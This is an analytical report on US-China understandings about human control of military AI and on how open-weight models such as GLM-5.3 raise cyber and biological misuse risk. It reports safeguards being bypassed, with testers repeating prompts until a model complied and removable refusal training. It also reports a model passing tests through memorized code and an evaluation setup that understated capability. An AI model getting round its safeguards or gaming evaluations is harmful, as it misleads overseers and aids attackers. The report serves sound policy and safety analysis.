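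The paper's "acceptable" systems may be highly autonomous, but they must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. If China means this literally, its standard is stricter than the American one. The Harpy drone would not meet it, because nobody controls its choice of target after launch, but the Harpy is not "unacceptable" either. Many weapons fall between China's two categories, including the ones militaries most want to buy.

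A narrow definition might be a sincere attempt to start with something every country could accept. It also suits China, which has large drone programs, because it lets Beijing support a ban in principle without giving up anything it is likely to build.

### What the two militaries are building

The clearest sign of American intentions is a plan for a new headquarters, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Hegseth announced it on September 30, 2026, and an internal memo of November 30 set its first deadlines, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon is to propose a commander to Trump by January 7, and the command should be able to begin operating by October 1, 2027. Congress must approve a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass a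 law in time.

The command's mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons and to win "the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more to stop a weapon than the weapon costs. The mission statement Vincent quotes does not mention human control. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth had already created a single manager for unmanned systems in the summer.

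Unmanned weapons are not always autonomous. Many of the small attack drones in the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, which aims to buy hundreds of thousands of them by 2027, rely on a pilot watching a video feed. The Air Force's new uncrewed fighters, which first flew in 2025, can fly much of a mission on their own, but officials have said that a person will authorize the use of weapons. Both arrangements will be harder to maintain as the number of drones grows, because the Pentagon cannot easily train a pilot for every cheap drone it buys. Jamming adds to the difficulty by making remote control unreliable.

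China is moving in the same direction. Its military parade in September 2025 included uncrewed combat aircraft, large underwater drones and four-legged robots. In October, Reuters reported that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI to carry out combat support tasks on its own. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed a test in which one soldier supervised a swarm of more than 200 drones. If a tenth of those drones reported a target within the same minute, the soldier would have about three seconds for each. In practice, the swarm would have to either request approval for very few targets or be allowed to attack without it.

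These displays are weak evidence of what either military could do in a war. Parades and television reports are meant to impress, and an American deadline is only a plan. They also rarely show who selects the targets, which often depends on a software setting that outsiders can't see.

### Votes at the United Nations and the summit in Spain

In November 2023, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee approved its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to five, with eight abstentions. The United States voted for it and China abstained. In November 2025, the committee approved that year's resolution by 156 votes to five. China abstained again, but the United States, now under Trump, voted against it, as did Russia. These resolutions are not binding and mainly call for more talks, so the American reversal was a rejection of the diplomatic process and did not change what the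 Pentagon may build.

Neither the United States nor China signed the final declaration at the February 2026 summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain. The declaration set out voluntary principles, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons, and 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. The United States had supported the declarations at both previous summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, while China had supported only the first. The two refusals are a discouraging sign for anyone who hopes to start with voluntary rules, because the declaration, unlike a treaty, would have required almost nothing of the countries that signed it. Nine months later, Trump and Xi reached a vaguer understanding on human involvement in military decisions.

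### The November conference in Geneva

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva from November 16 and failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

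*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text became weaker in stages. A clear majority had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. By Thursday evening, opponents had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday night, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another. At about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 neither was in the draft.

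The states eventually agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The result could be a binding protocol, a political declaration or nothing, and every member keeps its veto. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text throughout the week, although Russia raised the last objections. Løvold clearly favors a treaty and does not describe what China did, so the account is better evidence of how the wording changed than of how much each major power was responsible.

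Supporters of a treaty could now negotiate outside the convention, as countries did for land mines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s. Those treaties led many governments to destroy their stockpiles. Neither the United States nor China joined them, and given their recent positions, both countries would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons.

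## What the two leaders have agreed about human control of weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapons is out of reach, and the United States and China have made commitments on human control directly to each other only at two meetings between their presidents. In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published that statement. In Shenzhen two years later, Donald Trump and Xi reached a much broader agreement, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but there seems to be no joint text.

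### The 2024 nuclear statement

The leaders' whole commitment is one sentence. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both presidents agreed on the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The same words appear in the English version of the Chinese readout, *Xi meets Biden in Lima* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Commerce. The sentence does not mention AI, but it appears in a passage about AI in both documents. In the Chinese-language text by Xinhua reporters Han and Yang, it is the last clause of a sentence on AI governance.

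The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese readout includes the specific promise about nuclear weapons but leaves out this vaguer statement about military AI in general.

Washington had wanted the nuclear promise a year earlier. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser said the White House was interested in limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). Command and control means the people and systems through which a leader receives warnings and gives orders. The Woodside meeting did not produce formal talks on the subject. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that the two governments had rarely discussed military AI, and that the United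 States had already committed itself to human control of nuclear decisions. Washington had little to offer in exchange for a Chinese promise because it had already made its own without getting anything in return.

Mid-level officials from the two countries held their first talks on AI risk in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Harjani (2024) suggested in *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* that later rounds could discuss human control of nuclear weapons. At a summit on military AI in Seoul that September, about 100 countries were asked to adopt a similar pledge. Sixty did, but China did not, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*.

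Two months later, Xi accepted the sentence in Lima. When a reporter asked whether China's position had changed, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said only that there had been no agreement at Woodside and now there was one, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The wording may explain part of the change. The Seoul pledge covered actions that inform or carry out a nuclear decision, while the Lima sentence covers only the decision. China could therefore accept the Lima sentence and still use AI in everything that leads up to a launch order.

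Sullivan (2026) wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing with Washington, Beijing would reveal a difference with Moscow.

### Early warning and advice to commanders

A leader's decision to launch depends on what the warning system reports. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles. He was right, but an officer who trusted the computer more could have passed the warning on. The Lima sentence would have allowed that system, because humans still controlled the decision to launch.

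AI could make such errors harder to catch by weakening the checks between sensors. Suppose satellites and ground radars each report a nonexistent attack on one day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days, or every 2,700 years. Now suppose a single AI model interprets both sets of data, and one in ten of its false satellite alarms also leads it to misread the radar:

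chance of a double false alarm per day = 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

That is one every 27 years. A president would still make the decision, but would be a hundred times more likely to face two sensors that both falsely indicate an attack.

AI advice to commanders raises a similar problem. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to travel between the two countries, and detection and briefings use up much of that time. If a program ranks the responses and recommends immediate retaliation, a president with a few minutes left has little chance to examine the reasoning behind that advice. But AI could give leaders more time by identifying a faulty sensor sooner, so neither military is likely to give it up altogether.

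### Two accounts of the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent described the 2026 understanding in three ways during one CNBC interview on November 20, according to AsiaOne:

1. Humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", SI being the administration's term for AI.
2. AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. No major military operation should be "launched without a human being involved".

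These are different commitments. The first applies to decisions of every size, down to which truck a drone should follow. The second applies only to major actions but seems to cover them from start to finish. A government could satisfy the third by having an officer start an operation and leaving the rest to software. Bessent may have been speaking loosely on television and meant the same thing each time, but without a text nobody can say which version the presidents accepted.

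The Chinese readout of the meeting, published by Xiong, doesn't directly support any of the three. It presents keeping AI under human control as something Xi called for, not as an agreement, and his sentence doesn't mention weapons or the armed forces. Elsewhere, the readout uses the word "agreed" to describe the two sides' decision to draw up an action plan for their relationship.

Xi had already used the phrase at the White House in September, according to Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026). On October 23 Foreign Minister Wang Yi told two American visitors, John Thornton of the Asia Society and the columnist Thomas Friedman, that the two countries should keep the development of AI under human control. Wang was talking about AI in general and global rules for it, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*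 (2026). The phrase in the Shenzhen readout is therefore weak evidence that the presidents discussed weapons.

China does not appear to have confirmed or disputed Bessent's account since. The two governments have been more careful on other occasions. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* shows that in September they published almost identical sentences on the AI dialogue within about a day of each other. In 2024 they published the same sentence about nuclear weapons.

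Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a military commitment. He had a motive, having called the agreement one of the major achievements of Trump's trip. Or the presidents may have discussed military decisions and Beijing chose not to publish it, as it had left the sentence on military AI out of its 2024 readout. That precedent makes China's silence weaker evidence against Bessent's account. The most likely explanation is probably that Trump and Xi agreed in conversation that humans should stay involved, and that nobody negotiated the wording. This would also fit Trump's remark in Shenzhen that the two had not gone into definitions.

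### A launch, a swarm and a missile defense

The practical meaning of Bessent's words depends on which actions are "major" and whether a person who gave permission beforehand counts as "involved". The table gives judgments on both questions for three weapons.

| Case | "Major"? | If prior authorization is enough | If a person must approve each attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | A leader could switch on automatic retaliation in advance | Automatic retaliation is out |
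| Drone swarm attacking ships | Probably | The swarm may choose its own targets | The swarm must wait for approval |
| Ship's automatic missile defense | Usually not | Allowed | Allowed, unless the rule covers "any" decision |

Prior authorization matters even for a nuclear launch, the easiest case. A leader who fears a surprise attack that would kill everyone in authority might switch on a system that launches missiles by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with the capital. The Soviet Union considered something like this during the Cold War, though the system it built, Perimeter, reportedly kept officers in the process. Under the loosest reading of Bessent's words, a human was involved because the leader switched the system on. The 2024 sentence seems stricter, since "control" suggests that someone can still change the decision, and the leader could not do that if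 the attack had killed them.

Suppose an admiral sends a swarm of 100 drones to attack any warship they find in a stretch of sea over the next two hours. Sinking a destroyer with 300 people aboard would be a major action by most standards. A government could argue, however, that each drone's attack is small, or that the major operation was the campaign, which a human launched three days earlier. Under Bessent's third version, the admiral's order is enough to comply, but under the second, the swarm looks like a violation because software decides which ships to sink.

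Neither navy could accept the strictest reading, which requires a person for "any" military decision even during an attack, because it would forbid the automatic missile defense that navies have used for decades. A radar 20 meters above the water can first see a missile flying at five meters when it is about 28 kilometers away. At 850 meters per second, the missile reaches the ship in 33 seconds. Crews who expect an attack therefore switch on an automatic mode, in which the system detects, tracks and fires by itself.

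Prior authorization must therefore count in at least some cases. But if it counts for the ship's defense, the admiral can claim that it also counts for the swarm. To allow one and forbid the other, negotiators would need another distinction, such as whether there are people aboard the target, since a destroyer has a crew and an incoming missile does not. That rule would still depend on identifying the target correctly. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. People made that decision, but an automatic system could make the same mistake while taking what its designers considered a minor defensive action.

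### Why compliance is hard to check

Algorithms are much harder to count than missiles, as Sullivan points out, and discovering everything a given algorithm can do is harder still. A drone that waits for human approval and one that doesn't may differ by a single setting, which the owner could change by radio the day after an inspector confirmed it.

Inspectors could solve part of this problem by recording a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from the software and changes if anyone alters even one character of it. A matching hash on the next visit would show that the software was the same on both days. It would not show what the software does, or that the drone would run the same version in a war. Inspectors would have to study the software to learn what it does, and they would then also learn how it recognizes targets and how to fool it.

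Watching from a distance is less intrusive but tells an observer less. Suppose an American ship sees 60 Chinese drones attack 60 practice targets within ten seconds. If a person needs five seconds to approve each attack:

operators needed = 60 × 5 ÷ 10 = 30

The speed suggests autonomy, but China could reply that it had 30 operators in a room on shore. It could also produce its own records of their approvals.

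Nuclear command systems are more secret than drones, so inspections of them are even less likely. But a promise about nuclear launches needs less checking, because leaders already have strong reasons to keep that decision for themselves. The temptation to cheat is greater with drone swarms, because a side that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not.

Governments can still reduce some nuclear risks without inspecting each other. NTI (2026), an American nonprofit that works on nuclear dangers, summarized a workshop on "fail-safe" reviews, in which a country examines its own weapons and warning systems for ways they could go wrong. Such a review needs no negotiation, treaty or verification, and the country does not have to share the results. It could find the shared error in the satellite and radar example. But a secret review does little to reassure a rival, so it can only supplement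 an agreement on human control.

### Sun Chenghao's proposals

According to aisafetychina, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wants to extend the 2024 statement to other nuclear powers, including Britain, France and Russia, and to take the principle to the UN. Sun also wants to add "red lines" that both countries can accept and working procedures for assessing and controlling risks. Sun considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic.

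Britain and France should be easy to persuade, since they joined the United States in a similar promise in 2022. Russia would be harder, because its past opposition suggests that it would either refuse or demand weaker wording. The three Western powers' promise already covers actions that inform a nuclear decision, so they would be promising less than before if they signed the Lima sentence as a substitute.

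The greatest weakness of the 2024 sentence is what it leaves out, so adding detail would probably be more useful than adding signatures. One possible red line would allow AI to analyze warning data, but no leader should receive an attack warning unless a second sensor, interpreted without the same model, confirms it. Another would prohibit any AI system from transmitting a launch order. Neither side could verify these rules, but each could adopt them with little military disadvantage, and experts would have something more definite to discuss than "human control".

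Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also lists red lines for AI in nuclear command as a subject for cooperation, but warns that China would not accept a passive role in risk frameworks that the United States defines alone. Her warning is a reason for the two sides to draft the rules together, even though Washington has already written some of its own.

### Whether such declarations cost anything

Skeptics argue that governments lose nothing by promising not to do something they never intended to do. An expert quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023 said that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. The expert meant this as a reason to start with the subject, but it is also the best argument that the agreement changed little. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, according to the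 White House.

Later events give the skeptics more support. VOV World's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* noted at the time that it was unclear whether any talks or action would follow. The two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks for well over a year. The 2026 understanding has had no visible effect on weapons programs either. Ten days after Bessent described it, the Pentagon was setting deadlines for its new Autonomous Warfare Command.

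Sullivan replies that no security agreement with Beijing is easy, as the year of negotiation shows. In his view, the larger danger was that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything in either field. They had to start somewhere, and a simple principle gave them something to build on. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed an official dialogue on military AI that would build on the Lima agreement, and Sun's proposals also start from that agreement.

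The long negotiation proves less than Sullivan suggests. It shows that agreeing to the sentence hurt Beijing diplomatically, especially with Moscow, but not that the sentence restrained any weapon. The argument about expectations is better, because an officer who opposes automating part of the launch process can now cite the president's words, and a government that automated it would have to explain why it had broken a public promise. This works only if the promise is public and clear enough for others to recognize a violation.

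The 2024 sentence meets that standard for the narrow question it covers. The 2026 understanding falls short so far because China has not published it, and because a government could defend almost any weapon under one of Bessent's three versions of it. The two presidents could begin to fix this in Miami in mid-December by having both governments publish the same sentence on military AI, preferably one that defines "major".

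## How open-weight models can help non-state attackers

Trump and Xi can order their own armed forces to keep a person in charge of a weapon, but they don't command non-state attackers such as ransomware gangs. What these attackers can do with AI depends on which models they can get. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that during the May summit, government officials were worried that criminals or terrorists would use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to disrupt the financial system. Mythos Preview was a closed model, available only to organizations Anthropic had chosen. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that was almost as good at one of the most dangerous parts of hacking.

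### What a developer gives up by releasing the weights

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can suspend an attacker's account. It can also adjust its filters so that the same trick stops working for everyone else, or withdraw the model.

The developer of an open-weight model permanently loses these options because it cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes the resulting risk of misuse as irreversible for models with dangerous abilities. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, but the refusals are part of the weights, which anyone with a copy can change. The institute considers this training often easy to undo.

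Even refusals that nobody has removed offer less protection without monitoring. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and a closed service suspends any account after three refusals. An attacker with one account gets at least one answer with a probability of:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with a downloaded copy can try 100 times and raise the probability of succeeding at least once to 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Attackers can open new accounts on a closed service, but this takes time and leaves traces. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the British institute's hacking tasks, the testers repeated the request a few times until it complied.

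The strongest open-weight models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most users rent servers or pay a hosting company, which can do some monitoring. This is a real obstacle for an amateur but a smaller one for an organized gang. Attackers have reportedly installed open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The obstacle also shrinks over time. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the best models within a year, as listed in its *Open-weight models*.

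GLM-5.3, from the Beijing developer Z.ai, was the model that worried American companies most in 2026. When Z.ai unveiled it on August 14, the company warned that it was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models most capable of such attacks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai's security partners had two weeks to test GLM-5.3 before Z.ai released the weights and lost control of the model.

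Anthropic tested the safeguards Z.ai had added to GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past them in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. But the security firm Irregular, whose environments were involved in the summer's break-ins, also found that GLM-5.3 refused none of the firm's attack tasks.

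### The stages of a cyberattack

In a typical extortion attack, attackers first look for a way in, such as an unpatched program or an employee who can be tricked into revealing a password. They gain access to one machine, then move to others until they control the accounts used to run the network. They then copy or encrypt the victim's data, demand money, and try to collect it without getting caught.

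AI saves the most effort in the earlier stages. Kyle Chan, writing for Brookings, describes phishing messages tailored to each recipient and hundreds or thousands of agents searching for security holes in parallel. Both kinds of attack existed before AI but required many people. AI replaces more skill when it writes an exploit, a program that uses a flaw in software to do something the designers meant to prevent. Traditionally, a small number of specialists have written the reliable exploits for modern browsers.

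Attackers using these models still face other limits. People and software monitor a well-run network for intruders, and an agent that tries many approaches quickly is likely to set off alarms. Offline backups take away much of the leverage attackers gain by encrypting a victim's files. A model also does little to help a gang launder a ransom.

### How well open models write exploits

The best public evidence comes from ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and runs the model's code to see what it achieves. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker make the program run any instructions they choose.

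In July 2026, British and American government testers ran the test on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. Z.ai's earlier model, GLM-5.2, also did not achieve code execution on any of them.

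GLM-5.3 did. Japan's AI Safety Institute found that it reached the highest tier on eight flaws, and on seven of them the result was arbitrary code execution. Claude Opus 4.8 reached that tier on one flaw and GLM-5.2 on none. The full set of 41 tasks cost an estimated $679 and took about 74 hours:

cost per top-tier result = $679 ÷ 8 ≈ $85

The Japanese institute nearly missed this because GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61 points out of 16 in its first run, worse than its predecessor. The testers then checked the records and found that the model had submitted nothing for scoring on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings, mostly to do with how the testing software handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. A badly set up safety test can therefore make a model look harmless. This matters more for an open model because attackers can keep adjusting their own setup long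 after the official test is over.

Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview gave an even closer result. GLM-5.3 produced a working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (about 12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (about 14%), according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*. A difference of six successes could easily be due to chance.

These results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an up-to-date browser. The Japanese institute ran V8 without the sandbox that surrounds it in a real browser, and all the flaws were already public, so the model's training data may have included descriptions of them. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code helped the model in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Tests like these probably overstate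 how well the model would find unknown flaws in unfamiliar software.

Attackers can also exploit flaws that are already known. Firefox's developers publish fixes to the browser's code before users receive the update, and a fix reveals where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. The victim would only have had to click once. A criminal group can easily afford $1,000, so the main protection against this kind of attack is now getting the update to users quickly.

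### How well they carry out whole attacks

Writing an exploit is only part of an attack, and open models have been weaker at the rest. The British institute's test network, "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 machines. Going from first access to full control requires 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 reached step 17, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

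The network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders put in a path for the attacker to find. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Many schools, clinics and town councils are also small and weakly defended.

Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a harder set of 13 scenarios based on real incidents. The model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on one another, and recover from failures. It completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate, non-identical test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). A gang that relied on GLM-5.3 alone would fail most of the time, but it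 could attack again the next day at little cost. The British institute estimated that, at list prices, a long attempt on its test network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

### How long Mythos Preview's abilities stayed closed

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. The company expected other models to gain the same ability, so it gave trusted organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start. Those organizations used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

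Outside evidence supports much of Anthropic's account. *Frontier AI Models Achieve Dangerous Cyber-Offense Capabilities at Accelerating Pace* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ho (2026) reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

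The length of the head start depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Researchers measure this gap as the time since the best closed models performed as well as the best open model does now. The table adds each measured gap in hacking ability to April 2026.

| Measured by | Open models tested | Gap | Open models would match Mythos Preview in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK), 2025 | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 |
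| AISI (UK), 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months | August to November 2026 |
| CAISI (US), September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | August 2026 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | October to November 2026 |

The earliest date was right for writing exploits. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3's weights around August 28, between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and the two models were about equal in Anthropic's test. This was surprisingly fast. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend for closed models, a typical closed model would have reached its level in November 2026, and open models, four to seven months further behind, would have followed between March and June 2027.

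On broader measures, GLM-5.3 had probably not caught up with Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index, which combines several tests of hacking ability, a gap of six to seven months puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 also trails the newer Claude Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, by 54.4% to 78.0%, according to Z.ai's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. The restriction probably kept exploit writing at this level out of public hands for four to five months, and the full range of Mythos Preview's hacking skills for at least six.

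The gap seems to have narrowed since 2025, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports, as the British institute did, that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. However, DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall abilities were about eight months behind those of leading US models when CAISI tested it in April, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. The size of the gap depends a good deal on which open model is the latest and whether its developer focused on hacking-related skills.

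Four or five months is also a short time to repair software. Even if the Glasswing organizations had known about all 10,000 vulnerabilities on the first day, they and the software's developers would have had to fix 500 a week to finish in about 20 weeks. Users would still have had to install each fix, which can take months in a hospital with equipment that cannot easily be switched off.

### Documented misuse

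Most of the well-documented attacks involving AI used closed models. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including hospitals and emergency services. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. In November 2025, the company described a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, but only a few of the break-ins succeeded, and the model's output sometimes listed passwords as obtained that did not work.

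In February 2026, Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking criminal or small group with limited skills had used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. The attackers relied on weak passwords and usually moved on to an easier network when one was well protected. AI let them work on the scale of a larger team but did not give them the skill to defeat competent defenders.

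| Date | Case | Model | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (reported) | Malware in Ukraine that had a model write its commands | Open: Alibaba's Qwen | Probably the Russian state |
| Mid-2025 | Data theft and extortion at 17 or more organizations | Closed: Claude | Criminal |
| September 2025 | Spying on about 30 organizations | Closed: Claude | Chinese state, according to Anthropic |
| January–February 2026 | Break-ins at more than 600 firewalls | Commercial services that Amazon did not name | Criminal |
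| By mid-2026 | Attack planning with chatbots whose safeguards users had bypassed | Closed | Terrorist groups |
| By October 2026 | Models installed on hijacked cloud systems | Open | Unidentified |

The study of terrorist groups mentioned by The Decoder shows that developers have far from complete control over closed models. In the Ukrainian case, the malware used the open model through Hugging Face's online service instead of a private copy, so the host could have blocked its access. The hijacked cloud systems are the closest example of the danger described in the Journal's article, but little is known about who the attackers were or what they achieved.

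Anthropic could describe its cases in the table because it had records of what the attackers typed. Someone who runs a downloaded model leaves no such record with the model's developer, and investigators usually cannot tell from a piece of malicious code which model wrote it. The table is therefore not good evidence that criminals prefer closed models.

The main argument that the alarm over GLM-5.3 was exaggerated has the same problem. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, cited by Blanco, noted on October 6 that no serious attack had been publicly attributed to the model more than a month after its release. Somebody would probably have noticed a wave of crippling attacks, so Lambert's observation counts against the most alarming predictions. It is much weaker evidence against a moderate rise in ordinary extortion, because victims often keep extortion quiet and attackers could need more than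 a month to organize it.

### Biological weapons

Attackers have fewer chances to retry a biological attack than a cyberattack. They have to choose a disease or toxin and plan how to make it, obtain the starting materials and equipment, do the laboratory work, and spread the result in a form that still causes harm. A failed culture may take weeks to grow and give no clue about what went wrong, whereas a program that fails to run produces an error message within seconds.

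The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard the practical stages are. It had trained scientists and plenty of money, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. Nobody fell ill, largely because the cult had used a harmless vaccine strain. Its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway two years later used sarin, a chemical weapon.

AI models could help attackers most with knowledge. They can explain research papers, plan experiments and suggest why one failed, advice a beginner would otherwise get from an experienced colleague. Chan also worries about specialized design tools that could help make a pathogen more transmissible, and thinks AI could assist with dispersal. In the same collection, the Chinese scholar Qi Haotian replies that such tools are most dangerous when combined with weak laboratory oversight and easy access to materials across borders. Those conditions matter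 because a model cannot supply samples, laboratory equipment or manual skill.

Three studies, all of closed models, show how the amount of help depends on the stage:

- In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its partners published a test of practical virology problems. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly. Expert virologists, who had internet access and received questions in their own specialties, averaged 22.1%.
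- The next month, Anthropic published a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards off, scored 63%.
- In 2026 the research nonprofit Active Site published a trial with 153 novices who did real laboratory work on harmless materials. The tasks resembled steps in producing a virus. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

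Models thus appear to contain a lot of knowledge and to improve written plans considerably, but the laboratory trial found no clear benefit, though it did not rule one out. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis put the typical improvement at about 1.4 times, with an uncertainty range that included no effect. The participants also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

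Small improvements can add up because an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Suppose a group has a 40% chance of making a workable plan, 30% of getting the materials, 5% of completing the laboratory work and 20% of spreading the result effectively:

chance of success = 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.12%

If AI raises the first figure from 40% to 80% and the laboratory figure from 5% to 7%, the chance rises to about 0.34%, which is still small but almost three times as high. These numbers are invented, and the real ones would vary greatly between a lone amateur and a group with a trained microbiologist. Such a group might gain less from a better plan but more from help with a specific laboratory problem.

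There is much less evidence about open models in biology. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology. The retrained model was still weaker than o3 and only marginally better than existing open models. As described earlier, the Shanghai AI Laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks.

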